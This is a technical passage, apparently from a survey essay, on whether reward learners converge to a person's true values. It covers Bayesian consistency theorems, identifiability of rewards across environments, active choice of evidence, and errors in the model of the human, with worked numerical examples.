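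An agent that acts for someone needs the reward itself, since it has to judge which outcomes are better for them. Wu and Martin note that the best-fitting parameter generally has no real-life meaning. Bochkina observes that statisticians usually assume the best-fitting parameter is the parameter of interest, and that in machine learning they often ensure this by construction. A designer can do that when the aim is to predict, but when the aim is to find out what a person values, the best-fitting parameter is the right one only if the model of the human makes it so.

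Suppose someone slightly prefers the second of two options, with θ = −0.2 and β = 1, but tends to pick whatever comes first in a list. If the list order adds 0.5 to the log-odds of picking the first option, they pick it 57.4% of the time. A learner that ignores list order infers θ = 0.3 and predicts this rate exactly. When it chooses for the person, it always picks the first option, which makes them worse off by 0.2 each time.

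Reversing the list can reveal this error, because the person will then pick the same option only 33.2% of the time, while the learner still expects 57.4%. If each order had appeared equally often from the start, the learner would have settled on θ = −0.19, very close to the truth, although its model of the human would still be false.

Reordering the options doesn't help with the learner that assumed β = 2. As long as the person's β stays at 1, that learner will correctly predict their choices between these options at any stakes, because doubling the reward difference doubles the log-odds under both the true and false models. Every new choice will make the learner more certain that θ is 0.5.

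## The view that consistency theorems show only the agent's confidence in its own prior

Even when the human model is correct and the reward is identifiable, Doob's theorem allows exceptions on a set of rewards with prior probability zero, and the agent's prior determines which sets those are. On the sceptical view, the theorem therefore describes what an agent must expect of itself, and an outsider needs some further reason to expect the same.

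### What a prior can exclude

Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999), in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, give the extreme case, a prior that puts all its probability on one hypothesis. Doob's theorem applies, but the posterior is consistent only if that hypothesis is true. In the running example, suppose a learner is certain that θ = 0, meaning the person is indifferent, and the person picks the first option 73 times in 100. An indifferent person would pick it at least that often in only about two of every million such records. The learner has no other hypothesis, so it attributes the result to chance and still assigns 100% probability to converging to the truth.

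Few designers would choose that prior, and the obvious remedy is to spread the probability widely. How well this works depends on the sense in which a reward has zero prior probability. A normal prior, like any continuous prior, gives probability zero to every exact value of θ, but the learner can still find θ = 1 because it is in the prior's support, meaning that every interval around it has positive probability. A learner whose prior is confined to θ ≥ 2 can never find it. A reward that the designer thinks unlikely, with a prior probability of one in a billion, is in a better position than θ = 1 is under either of these priors. The table is for a correct, smooth and identifiable model with independent observations.

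| Prior probability of the true reward | Finitely many unknowns | Infinitely many unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, however small | Posterior concentrates on it | Posterior concentrates on it |
| Zero, but positive for every neighbourhood | Posterior concentrates on it | Posterior may concentrate on it, on something false, or on nothing |
| Zero for some whole neighbourhood | Posterior never concentrates on it | Posterior never concentrates on it |

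### Why infinitely many unknowns are different

Suppose the reward depends on an infinite list of weights. One designer's prior draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another designer's prior is the same except that the standard deviation is 1.1. The two priors are nearly the same for any single weight. But by the law of large numbers, the first designer is certain that the average squared weight over the whole list is 1, and the second is certain that it is 1.21. Each designer gives probability zero to a set of rewards that the other is certain contains the true one. So a guarantee that holds for almost every reward under one prior need not cover any of the rewards the other designer expects.

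The learner may still succeed in such cases, but it can also fail badly. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) reviews the standard example, which David Freedman published in 1963. The observations are positive integers drawn from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. They could be the number of songs played by a person who stops after each song with probability 1/4, and so plays four on average. Freedman's prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution. Yet with probability 1 the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, under which the person would play about 1.3 songs on average.

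A simple prior with the same behaviour shows how this can happen. It puts most of its probability on parameter 3/4 and spreads the rest over truncated copies of the truth. Copy m matches the real person except that it never plays more than m songs in a session, and it has prior weight e^(−2^m). Every neighbourhood of the truth contains all the copies with large enough m, so the truth is in the support. But a single session of more than m songs refutes copy m, and for every m such a session eventually occurs. After 1,000 sessions the longest has almost certainly reached 20 songs, so the surviving copies have a total prior weight below about e^(−1,000,000). The evidence favours them over parameter 3/4 by a factor of only about e^2,200, or 2.2 nats per session.

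This prior fails Schwartz's condition on KL neighbourhoods. Each copy gives probability zero to something that happens, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, however closely it matches the truth on short sessions. Belot (2013) points out in *Bayesian Orgulity* that Freedman's result is very general. For any true distribution and any false one, some prior has the truth in its support and leads the learner to the false one.

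Freedman proved in 1965 that when the number of possible outcomes is infinite, the pairs of truth and prior for which the posterior is consistent form a meagre set. A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that misses it. Meagre sets are small in a topological sense, so inconsistency is typical in that sense. Belot adds that a typical prior, in the same sense, has the whole space in its support but is consistent only at a meagre set of truths. With finitely many outcomes, a typical prior is consistent everywhere.

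A meagre set can still have high probability, though. A fair coin has probability 1 of producing heads half the time in the long run, yet the sequences that do so form a meagre set. Designers also don't pick priors at random. Freedman's theorem is good evidence that broad support is not enough in infinite-dimensional problems, but it doesn't show how often the priors people use will fail.

### Priors proposed for real use

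Freedman built his priors to fail, and Bayesians replied that nobody would use them. Diaconis and Freedman answered with a kind of prior that a statistician had proposed for practical work. Suppose each rating a person gives equals a true value plus an error. The errors are symmetric around zero, but the learner does not know their distribution. It gives the true value a standard normal prior and the error distribution a Dirichlet prior, a common prior over distributions. This Dirichlet prior is centered on a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. To keep the errors symmetric, the learner averages each distribution with its mirror image.

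This prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the real error distribution, but Diaconis and Freedman prove that the estimate is inconsistent for some smooth error distributions with three peaks, the tallest at zero. If the true value is 0, the estimate from a large sample is near some positive number γ about half the time and near −γ the other half. The mean or median of the same ratings would be close to 0.

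The cause is that, for these error distributions, the learner ends up estimating almost as if it had assumed Cauchy errors. Take the simplest version, in which every error is either 2 or −2. Apart from a constant, the average log loss of a Cauchy curve centred at c is

½·ln(1 + (2 − c)²) + ½·ln(1 + (2 + c)²).

This is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, at the true centre, c = 0, and ln 4, or 1.39 nats, at c = √3 and c = −√3. After 1,000 ratings, the likelihood at each wrong centre is typically about e^223 times the likelihood at the true one, and a small imbalance between high and low ratings determines which wrong centre has the higher likelihood. Diaconis and Freedman then smooth the two-point distribution into one with three peaks. A crowd in which some people habitually overrate and others underrate could produce peaks like these. When the error distribution has a single peak, the same prior gives consistent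 estimates.

Other priors work whatever the true distribution is. For distributions over the positive integers, Freedman proposed tail-free priors, which work like breaking a stick. A random fraction of the stick becomes the probability of outcome 1, an independent random fraction of what remains becomes the probability of outcome 2, and so on. Under mild conditions on the fractions, the posterior is consistent at every distribution, including the song-player's. The designer can choose the prior freely for any finite number of outcomes and break the stick for the rest, so a consistent prior can approximate any prior.

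However, Freedman and Diaconis (1983) show in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* that this guarantee can fail. Mixing a tail-free prior with a single hypothesis of positive probability can make the posterior inconsistent. Such mixtures are natural because they express a hunch that one particular distribution might be exactly right.

### Whether an agent may doubt its own convergence

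The philosopher Belot used these results to object to Bayesianism as an account of rationality. A Bayesian agent is as sure of reaching the truth about a process with infinitely many outcomes as about a coin, even though typical priors succeed only for the coin.

Belot's main argument concerns an agent that watches a person choose endlessly between two options and asks whether the person will eventually settle on one for good. No finite record answers this question. Belot counts the agent as open-minded if, whatever it has seen, some further choices would raise its probability for "yes" to at least one half and others would lower it below one half. If these two kinds of continuation alternate forever, the agent changes its mind infinitely often. Belot proves that the records with this effect are topologically typical, in the sense that all the others form a meagre set, yet the agent must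 give probability zero to ever facing one.

Changing the prior doesn't help much. If the agent fails on only countably many records, a small change to its prior can fix them all, but the agent then fails on infinitely many others. Belot concludes that Bayesianism is at fault for "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty".

Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that no prior can be open-minded about every question, because it would have to give positive probability to each of uncountably many records, which is impossible. Closing one's mind can also be sensible. Someone who thinks a coin has a fixed, unknown bias can rule out a constant sequence for good after seeing one head and one tail. Huttegger also denies that we should give a set positive probability because it is topologically large, since topology is about closeness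 and probability is about rational belief. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and the fair coin example supports it.

Huttegger's other reply starts from the fact that agents only see finite records. If the prior gives every finite record positive probability, then for any finite length, each infinite record on which the agent fails matches some infinite record on which it succeeds up to that length, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two kinds. Huttegger therefore proposes a mathematical framework that ignores differences of probability zero, and in it convergence has no exceptions. But the agent's own prior determines which differences have probability zero, so the framework will not reassure anyone who doubts the prior. It also doesn't answer Freedman's example, because the song-player's observer is badly wrong about ordinary finite records.

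Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think that several critics have answered a stronger claim than Belot makes. They read Belot as asking only that rationality permit agents to doubt their own convergence, not that it require them to. They defend a reply by Adam Elga, who gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable list of exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Bruno de Finetti had already objected that this rule forbids a fair lottery with one ticket for every integer. Without the rule, an agent can coherently give positive probability to its own failure to converge.

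Nielsen and Stewart prove that this option is always available. Any assignment of probabilities to finite records extends to a finitely additive prior that gives probability 1 to every set whose complement is meagre. The agent then doubts that it will converge to the truth wherever failure to converge is topologically typical. Its predictions about any finite number of future choices stay the same, so its doubt does not affect bets that finitely many observations can settle. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the priors proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart support deceptive beliefs, which converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

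*Pride and Probability* narrows the dispute by sorting problems by complexity. Convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of problem, but every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is atypical. For reward learning, the statistical counterexamples are probably the more serious worry, because they concern quantities a designer would want to estimate.

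### Choosing a prior that will learn

Statisticians have mostly responded by looking for priors that guarantee consistency. Barron and colleagues keep Schwartz's requirement that the prior give positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, which rules out priors like Freedman's. They also limit the prior probability of very rough distributions, whose densities could jump up exactly where the data happen to fall. Roughly, the prior probability outside a manageable set of distributions must shrink exponentially with the number of observations. Under these conditions, the posterior concentrates on distributions that are close to the truth in a strong sense, meaning that they give every event a similar probability.

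Consistency at every truth also answers part of the sceptical complaint. Diaconis and Freedman prove, under a continuity condition, that a prior has this property exactly when every other Bayesian, whatever their prior, is certain that their predictions and the agent's will come to agree, though in a weaker sense than in the Blackwell-Dubins theorem. Unlike Doob's theorem, this result also gives everyone else who accepts the same human model a reason for confidence.

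Diaconis and Freedman agree that someone who really holds a precise prior should use it and ignore exceptions of probability zero. But people usually have only rough opinions and choose the details of their priors for mathematical convenience. The data overwhelm those details when there are a few unknowns, but Diaconis and Freedman warn that when there are very many, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

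They suggest testing a prior on imaginary data. A designer could simulate people with various rewards, compute the posteriors, and revise the prior if the results look unreasonable. This would reveal the problems in both the song example and the Cauchy example, but only if the designer thought to simulate the right case.

### Which reward learners are at risk

A reward has finitely many unknowns if it is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features, or a table with a separate entry for each action in each of finitely many states, such as the 100 rewards on the five-by-five grid. Even the 10^400 possible houses in the Minecraft experiment form a finite list. In all these cases, a prior with broad support is enough for consistency if the model is smooth, correct and identifiable. Diaconis and Freedman expect similar trouble in large finite samples when there are many unknowns, but they offer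 this as an opinion, without a theorem.

The number of unknowns becomes infinite when the reward can be any function of outcomes that vary continuously or of situations with infinitely many features. A Gaussian process is a common prior for such functions. It gives the rewards of any finite set of outcomes a joint normal distribution.

Some consistency results cover spaces of this size. The closest to reward learning is a theorem on yes-or-no responses that Diaconis and Freedman summarise in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*. Applied to choices, the theorem covers a person who picks between two options in situations described by an infinite list of yes-or-no features. If β is known to be 1, the probability f of picking the first option determines the reward difference between the options, so learning f in every situation is equivalent to learning the reward difference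 in every situation.

The learner considers a series of theories and gives theory k prior weight w_k. Under theory k, only the first k features matter, and each of their 2^k combinations has its own choice probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the data cover the combinations of features evenly, the posterior is consistent at every f except possibly that of a person who is indifferent in every situation.

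Suppose the learner observes 2^20 (about a million) choices from an indifferent person, one for each combination of the first 20 features. Theory 0, under which no features matter, is true, but it leaves the single choice probability unknown, which makes its predictions somewhat less accurate. Under theory 20 and all later theories, every choice belongs to a different combination, so each has a predicted probability of exactly one half. The record is therefore about 800 times more probable under each of these theories than under theory 0.

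The outcome depends on the weights. If w_k is proportional to 1/2^k, the posterior still favors theory 0 by about 640 to one. If w_k is proportional to 1/(k+1)², it favors theory 20 and later theories by about 40 to one, and these odds grow with more data. With the second set of weights, the learner treats almost every new situation as unknown, even after a million choices. It is at least uncertain rather than confidently wrong, and it would learn any other pattern of preferences.

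Setting aside 1% of the prior for exact indifference restores consistency, because that hypothesis predicts as well as the complex theories do, and the prior weight of the theories that still match it keeps shrinking. But with the slowly falling weights, the odds are three to one against indifference after a million choices. They become even after about 10^18 choices and reach 99 to one in its favor only after roughly 2^6,000. A positive prior probability guarantees success in the limit, but convergence can be too slow to be useful.

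Numerical ratings with normal errors of known variance are easier. Diaconis and Freedman prove that if each theory gives its unknown values independent standard normal priors, the posterior is consistent at every reward function whose square has a finite average. With flat priors, which may look more neutral, the posterior is inconsistent at every such function unless the weights fall extremely fast, and even weights proportional to 1/k! fall too slowly.

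Consistency also does not ensure that the posterior has the right width. Diaconis and Freedman describe a 1993 analysis by Dennis Cox of a smooth function with a Gaussian prior, observed at evenly spaced points with normal errors. In this setting, the spread of the posterior around its mean can differ radically from the spread of the estimates around the truth. With infinitely many unknowns, a learner's 95% intervals may therefore contain the person's real reward much more or less than 95% of the time, even if the learner's model of the person's errors is exactly right.

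## When the remaining ambiguity matters and what evidence removes it

An agent can be permanently uncertain about a reward and still know what to do. The optimists and those who think behaviour leaves part of the reward undetermined accept the same theorems. Much of their disagreement is about whether different rewards in an identified set make different actions optimal, and how hard it is to find evidence that would shrink the set.

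### Ambiguity tolerance

Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether leftover ambiguity does any harm. Treat the evidence as a function f of the reward, and treat whatever the agent computes from the reward as another function g. With unlimited data, the learner ends up with some reward R′ that fits the evidence as well as the true reward R* does, so f(R′) = f(R*). The application tolerates the ambiguity if, for all such pairs,

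f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

If g returns the optimal policy, the leftover ambiguity is harmless when every reward in the identified set recommends the same policy.

Potential shaping passes this test in the environment where the learner observed the person, and it even preserves the ranking of all policies. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent because reinforcement learning often finds a good policy rather than the best one. Evidence that shows only the best option does not determine the ranking. For example, rewards of 10, 9 and 0 for three options have the same best option as rewards of 10, 0 and 9, but a different second best.

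If the posterior still includes both R and −R, no policy is optimal under both in any environment, unless all policies are equally good. Such a policy would have both the highest and the lowest value under R. Maximizing the mean reward doesn't remove the risk. If the agent gives 99% probability to R and 1% to −R, the mean reward is 0.98·R, so the agent acts exactly as if it were certain of R, and it follows the worst possible policy if the true reward is −R.

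Whether an unknown scale matters depends on the decision. In the running example with β between 0.5 and 2, the posterior for θ ends up spread between 0.5 and 2. The first option is better throughout that range, so the agent knows which one to pick. But if getting the first option lowers the person's reward by 0.7, it is worth getting only when θ exceeds 0.7. The posterior mean is 1.04, so the agent goes ahead. It has a 23% chance of being wrong, and further choices of this kind cannot reduce that chance.

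Most kinds of evidence in Skalse and colleagues' catalogue are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. The main exception is error-free comparisons, which reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Suppose a person always prefers A to B and B to C. Rewards of 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C fit these choices, and so do rewards of 10, 4 and 0. An agent choosing between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C should take B under the first set of rewards and the coin flip under the second.

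### When the environment changes

Shaping can become harmful when the environment's dynamics change. In the town example with γ = 0.9, the true reward gives 10 for entering the café and 0 for everything else, while the shaped reward gives 4.5 for going out, −5 for going home and 5 for entering the café. Going out for coffee is optimal under both.

Now suppose the lock on the front door jams, so the door opens from the street but not from inside. Someone at home who tries to go out stays there. The table gives the value of each choice for a person standing in the street.

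| Town | Choice in the street | Value under the true reward | Value under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lock jams | Enter the café | 10 | 5 |
| Before the lock jams | Go home | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| After the lock jams | Enter the café | 10 | 5 |
| After the lock jams | Go home | 0 | 35.5 |

Under the shaped reward, each attempt to leave the house is still worth 4.5, so trying the door forever is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45. Going home is therefore worth −5 + 0.9 × 45 = 35.5, and an agent with this reward would send the person home to keep trying the door.

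The 4.5 was the discounted potential of arriving in the street, 0.9 × 5, but the learner credited it to the action of going out because that action had always led to the street. For a learner that averages over its posterior, the result depends on the prior. With the independent normal priors used earlier, the mean reward still favours the café, at 0.29 against −8.8 for going home. A learner whose prior favoured the shaped reward would make the mistake, and no amount of evidence from the old town would correct it.

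One could attach rewards to outcomes instead of actions, so that only reaching the street earns the 4.5. Shaping is then harmless under any dynamics, as long as γ stays the same. But nobody in the old town ever tried to leave and failed, so the old evidence doesn't constrain the reward for that outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result: for any expected rewards one assigns to the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward in the old identified set produces exactly those values in the new environment.

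In the earlier example, an action led to sunshine or rain with equal probability, so a reward of 5 for either outcome had the same average as −90 for sunshine and 100 for rain. If the chance of sunshine rises to 90%, the first pair of rewards still averages 5, but the second averages −71. This example requires rewards that vary with the outcome. Restricting rewards to states and actions rules it out, but the jammed door problem can still occur.

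### Behaviour in two environments

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence leaves a smaller identified set than either source alone, if neither contains all the information in the other. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so observing people in several environments is more promising.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out when two environments are enough. They assume entropy regularisation, which means that the person maximises total discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, a measure of how evenly they spread those choices over the actions. This produces a Boltzmann-style policy, with 1/λ in the role of β. For any observed policy π and any function v that gives a number to each state, exactly one reward leads to that policy and has v as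 its value function:

r(s, a) = λ·ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′).

Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Choices in one environment depend on the immediate reward combined with the value of what follows, so they leave one number per state undetermined.

Suppose the same reward also governs behaviour in a second environment, with discount factor γ̃ and transition probabilities T̃. The formula then gives a second expression for r, with its own unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each action in each state. The solution is unique up to a constant if the two environments are value-distinguishing. This means that the equations

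w(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃·Σ T̃(s′|s, a)·w̃(s′), for all s and a,

hold only when w or w̃ is constant. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two such environments determines the reward up to an added constant, unless no single reward fits both. The constant makes no difference to behaviour in a process that never ends.

The same argument works for the Boltzmann-rational person in the town, who plans with ordinary optimal Q-values. Suppose we also observe this person when γ is 0.5, perhaps because the outing now has a 44% chance of ending at each step. Under the true reward, they go out from home 92.4% of the time, while the shaped reward predicts 97.1%. Each choice at home favours the true reward by 0.027 nats on average, so about 400 such choices favour it by a factor of e^11. In the town, observing behaviour under both discount factors determines even the constant, because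 the café ends the episode, so a bonus for every step would make people linger.

A deadline can do the same work within one environment. On the last step before everything ends, the future no longer matters, so choices show immediate rewards alone. At that point, a person at home with the true reward is equally likely to stay or go out, while the shaped reward predicts that they go out 98.9% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour up to a known deadline fixes the reward up to a constant if three conditions hold:

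- the reward for each action stays the same over time, and the learner knows the reward for finishing in each state;
- the person could be in any of the states just before the deadline;
- different plans divide the person's time between the states in sufficiently varied ways.

If the first two hold and the third fails, some of the ambiguity remains.

### When more environments do not help

The two-environment theorem assumes that the policies are known exactly, and estimating them well enough can take an enormous amount of data when the environments are similar. If the second discount factor in the town is 0.89 instead of 0.5, a person in the street enters the café 88.9% of the time under the true reward and 88.4% under the shaped reward. Distinguishing the two rewards by a factor of e^11 would take more than 100,000 choices in the street. Cao and colleagues describe this in terms of conditioning,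 which is how much small errors in the estimated policies change the solution to the equations.

The theorem also requires the learner to know λ and the dynamics of both environments. As in a single environment, the scale of the reward is undetermined if λ is unknown, and so is its sign if the learner allows for a person who always favours worse actions. The reward must also be the same in both environments, which is doubtful when the evidence comes from two people, because someone who is less patient may also care less about coffee. Following one person through changing circumstances avoids that problem, as long as their tastes don't change.

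*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the condition that a designer can check before observing anybody. For each action a, let T_a and T̃_a be the matrices of transition probabilities in the first and second environments, and let γ and γ̃ be the discount factors. The test uses the matrix formed by placing I − γT_a beside I − γ̃T̃_a for each action and stacking the results. With n states, two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. For three environments, a similar matrix must have rank 3n − 1, and so on. Errors in estimated transition probabilities can give a misleading rank, so Rolland and colleagues also derive a safety margin that allows for them.

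Two environments are often enough to remove the ambiguity. All 100 randomly generated pairs with 18 states and five actions passed the test. On a grid of 100 squares, raising the chance that a move went astray from 20% to 40% was enough, and so was changing only the discount factor.

The test always fails when part of the state is exogenous, meaning that it changes independently of what the person does. Suppose the weather in the town is sunny or rainy, and that entering the café now leads back home instead of ending the episode, so the episode never ends. Add 3 to the reward of every action on sunny days. The person can't influence the weather or end the episode, so the addition raises the value of all plans equally and changes no choices. This holds for every discount factor and every pattern of weather, so we can't learn how much the person likes sunshine, however many environments we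 observe them in. The ambiguity is harmless to an agent that can't affect the weather either, but it matters to one that is booking the person a holiday, because that agent can choose a sunnier place.

Rolland and colleagues show that a partly identified reward leads to the right policy in a new environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow the identified set further. In a grid with an exogenous wind, no number of experts was enough to identify the reward. But after four experts had acted under different wind patterns, further experts added no information, and the learned reward gave the right policy under other wind patterns.

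Restricting the form of the reward can also reduce the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies independently of its choices. With an unrestricted reward over 400 states, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, two environments identified the three weights exactly. This approach assumes that nothing else matters to the firm, and if that is wrong, behaviour in those environments might not reveal the error.

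### Choosing environments by what they reveal

Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it helps to choose where to collect them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies a learner that picks an environment from a fixed set and asks an expert for demonstrations there. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of features the learner knows.

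One measure of the information in an environment is curvature, the second derivative of the optimal value with respect to the reward weights. High curvature in some direction means that a small change to the weights in that direction changes the expert's behaviour a lot, so a few demonstrations are enough to estimate them. If the curvature is zero, the behaviour doesn't change at all, and the learner can't learn anything about that direction from any number of demonstrations in that environment. Shaping and rewards in places the expert cannot reach both produce directions with zero curvature.

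The learner starts by visiting each environment in turn until its estimate is reliable enough to guide the search. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that is most informative about what is still uncertain. Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss over the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on the number of environments.

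For an environment outside the set, their bound has a second term, which grows with the new environment's curvature in directions that had zero curvature in all the available environments. More demonstrations in the available environments do not reduce this term. In the jammed door example, going out never failed in the old town, so watching people there for another day would not help, but watching someone deal with a sticky lock for an afternoon might.

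In an experiment with 100 random mazes, a version of the method without the initial tour needed only 20 demonstrations to match the learner's result from 100 demonstrations with the mazes taken in turn. This version often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same. The advantage disappeared when all the environments revealed the same things about the reward.

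The gains on unseen environments were smaller but still clear. After 100 demonstrations in a varied set of environments, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.126 for active choice, 0.196 for taking environments in turn and 0.244 for staying in one. These results support the method for choosing environments, but they don't show how well it would work with people, because the experts were simulated and followed the assumed model exactly.

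### Normalisation makes an estimate converge without new evidence

An estimate can also converge because the designer has decided which member of the identified set to report. The economists' assumption about the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor, works this way. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the proof that this determines everything else, following a result of Magnac and Thesmar from 2002. Set the anchor's reward to zero and λ to 1. The value function must then satisfy

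V(s) = γ·Σ T(s′|s, anchor)·V(s′) − ln π(anchor|s).

Everything in this equation except V is observable or known. The equation has exactly one solution because γ is below 1, and V and the policy together give the reward of every action.

Kang calls the assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", because for any behaviour, some reward with a zero anchor fits. That is true, and for the same reason the observed behaviour can't show whether the anchor is right. In the town, suppose a designer sets the rewards for staying at home and entering the café to zero. The only reward that fits then gives 9 for going out and −10 for going home. It reproduces the 71% and 87% exactly, but it describes a person with no interest in coffee. With enough data, the posterior under this normalisation becomes arbitrarily narrow. After the lock jams, going home is worth 71 and coffee is worth 0.

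An anchor provides evidence about the reward when its value comes from outside the data, but not when it is set to zero for convenience. In a classic study of bus maintenance, for example, the anchor action was replacing the engine, and its payoff was the cost of a new engine.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule to pick one reward from the compatible set. They prove bounds on how fast their estimate approaches this reward, but state that the rule selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity. The estimate can therefore become precise even though the chosen reward may be far from what the person values.

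Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn the split between reward and potential instead of fixing it by convention. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of the learner's current policy, using a score built from a reward and a potential. Kang shows that even perfect training recovers only the expert's choice probabilities. Separating the reward from the potential, which removes the shaping ambiguity, requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that actions have predictable results.

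### Demonstrators who are still learning

So far, the demonstrators have known what they want and how to get it. Someone who has just joined a film service may try comedies and documentaries before learning that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences from the films they choose, without seeing how much they enjoy each one.

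A no-regret learner is one whose average shortfall per choice, compared with always taking the best action, tends to zero. An observer who always predicts that the learner's most recent choice is its favourite has a total loss at most 1 greater than the learner's own. But no method can guarantee good estimates of the reward itself, because for any method there is some no-regret learner on which the method's total error grows in proportion to the number of choices.

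Suppose thrillers are worth 1 and comedies are worth either 0.9 or 0. Somebody who watches only thrillers has no regret and leaves the same viewing record in either case. However long that record is, any estimate of the value of comedies is off by at least 0.45 in one of the two cases. This ambiguity is harmless while there are thrillers to watch. If the service loses them, an agent choosing between a comedy and a documentary worth 0.5 cannot tell from the record which is better.

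The second model is a Boltzmann-rational person, who keeps making mistakes and so reveals more about the reward. The person's own estimate of the reward gradually converges to the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the whole reward in this case, once the sum of the rewards over all actions is fixed. Their method treats the overall frequency of each action as if it were the final choice probability, since the early choices eventually stop mattering.

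Suppose the person in the running example picks at random for the first 100 choices, then realises that θ = 1. An observer who doesn't account for this change estimates θ at about 0.89 after 1,000 choices and 0.99 after 10,000. The error of 0.11 after 1,000 choices is larger than the posterior standard deviation of 0.07, so for a while the observer is somewhat too confident in a value that is too low. The observer can still eventually learn the tastes of someone who is slow to discover them, if those tastes are settled, the person's errors shrink fast enough and the observer knows β.

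### Evidence the agent chooses for itself

An agent that decides which questions to ask can stop learning even when the reward is identifiable. For the posterior to concentrate, the agent must keep making every observation needed to distinguish the true reward from the alternatives.

Daniel Russo proved a sharp version of this in 2016 for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options of unknown quality and sees a noisy result. If the agent's probabilities of picking an option sum to infinity over all rounds, the posterior for that option's quality concentrates on the truth. If the sum is finite, every interval of possible qualities keeps positive probability forever. The result assumes a standard family of outcome distributions and a prior density that is bounded and nowhere close to zero.

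Economists had already found that a rational agent may choose to stop experimenting. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a shop experimenting with two prices can settle permanently on the worse one. In 1988, David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer studied a general problem in which an agent's actions affect both its rewards and what it learns. The agent's beliefs always converge, by the same martingale argument as in Doob's theorem, but not necessarily to the truth. They can stop changing when all the remaining hypotheses make the same predictions about the results of the agent's preferred action. The best strategy leads to complete learning in some problems but not in others.

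Suppose an assistant plans 100 dinners. The usual dish is worth 0 to the person and a new dish is worth θ, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Before the first dinner, the assistant can ask the person to choose between the dishes any number of times, and each question reduces the total value by 0.05. With β = 1, each answer moves the log-odds by one nat. The assistant learns nothing from serving dinner.

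An assistant that looks only one question ahead asks once. If the person picks the new dish, the probability of θ = 1 rises to 73.1%. A second answer in favour would not change the plan to serve it, and an answer against would restore even odds, at which the new dish is still no worse than the usual one. No single answer can improve the plan, so the assistant assigns zero value to another question and stops. In 26.9% of cases it has chosen the wrong dish for all 100 dinners, so the average loss is 26.9. A few more questions would have almost eliminated that loss for a small penalty.

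An assistant that plans properly keeps asking until one dish leads by seven answers, which takes about 15 questions on average. Its expected loss, including the penalty for asking questions, is about 0.85. For about one person in 1,100, it stops at the wrong dish, and its posterior on that dish stays at 99.9% for good. Doob's theorem doesn't apply to either assistant, because the evidence ends.

If the dinners go on indefinitely, the assistant can guarantee that it learns the truth by asking on day t with probability 1/t. These probabilities add up to infinity, so it never stops asking, but it asks only about 10 questions in the first 10,000 days and 14 in the first million. After 10,000 days, the typical odds in favour of the truth are only about 90 to one. If it asks with probability 1/t² instead, it asks fewer than two questions on average over all time and never becomes sure which dish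 the person prefers.

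## How much an error in the human model costs and whether the agent can notice it

More evidence helps a learner only if the learner interprets it correctly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) cites a 2017 essay by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans for the view that models of how people choose will probably always be somewhat wrong. It therefore matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

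In the running example, a learner that assumes β = 1.1 when the true value is 1 settles on θ = 0.91 instead of 1, so a 10% error in the model causes a 9% error in the reward. Other modeling errors of about the same size can cause far larger errors in the reward, and some can reverse the conclusion.

### Simulated people with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage in simulation, because with a real person nobody knows the true reward to compare the answer with. A rational planner finds the value V of each state by repeating the Bellman update until the values stop changing:

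V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a)·(R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)).

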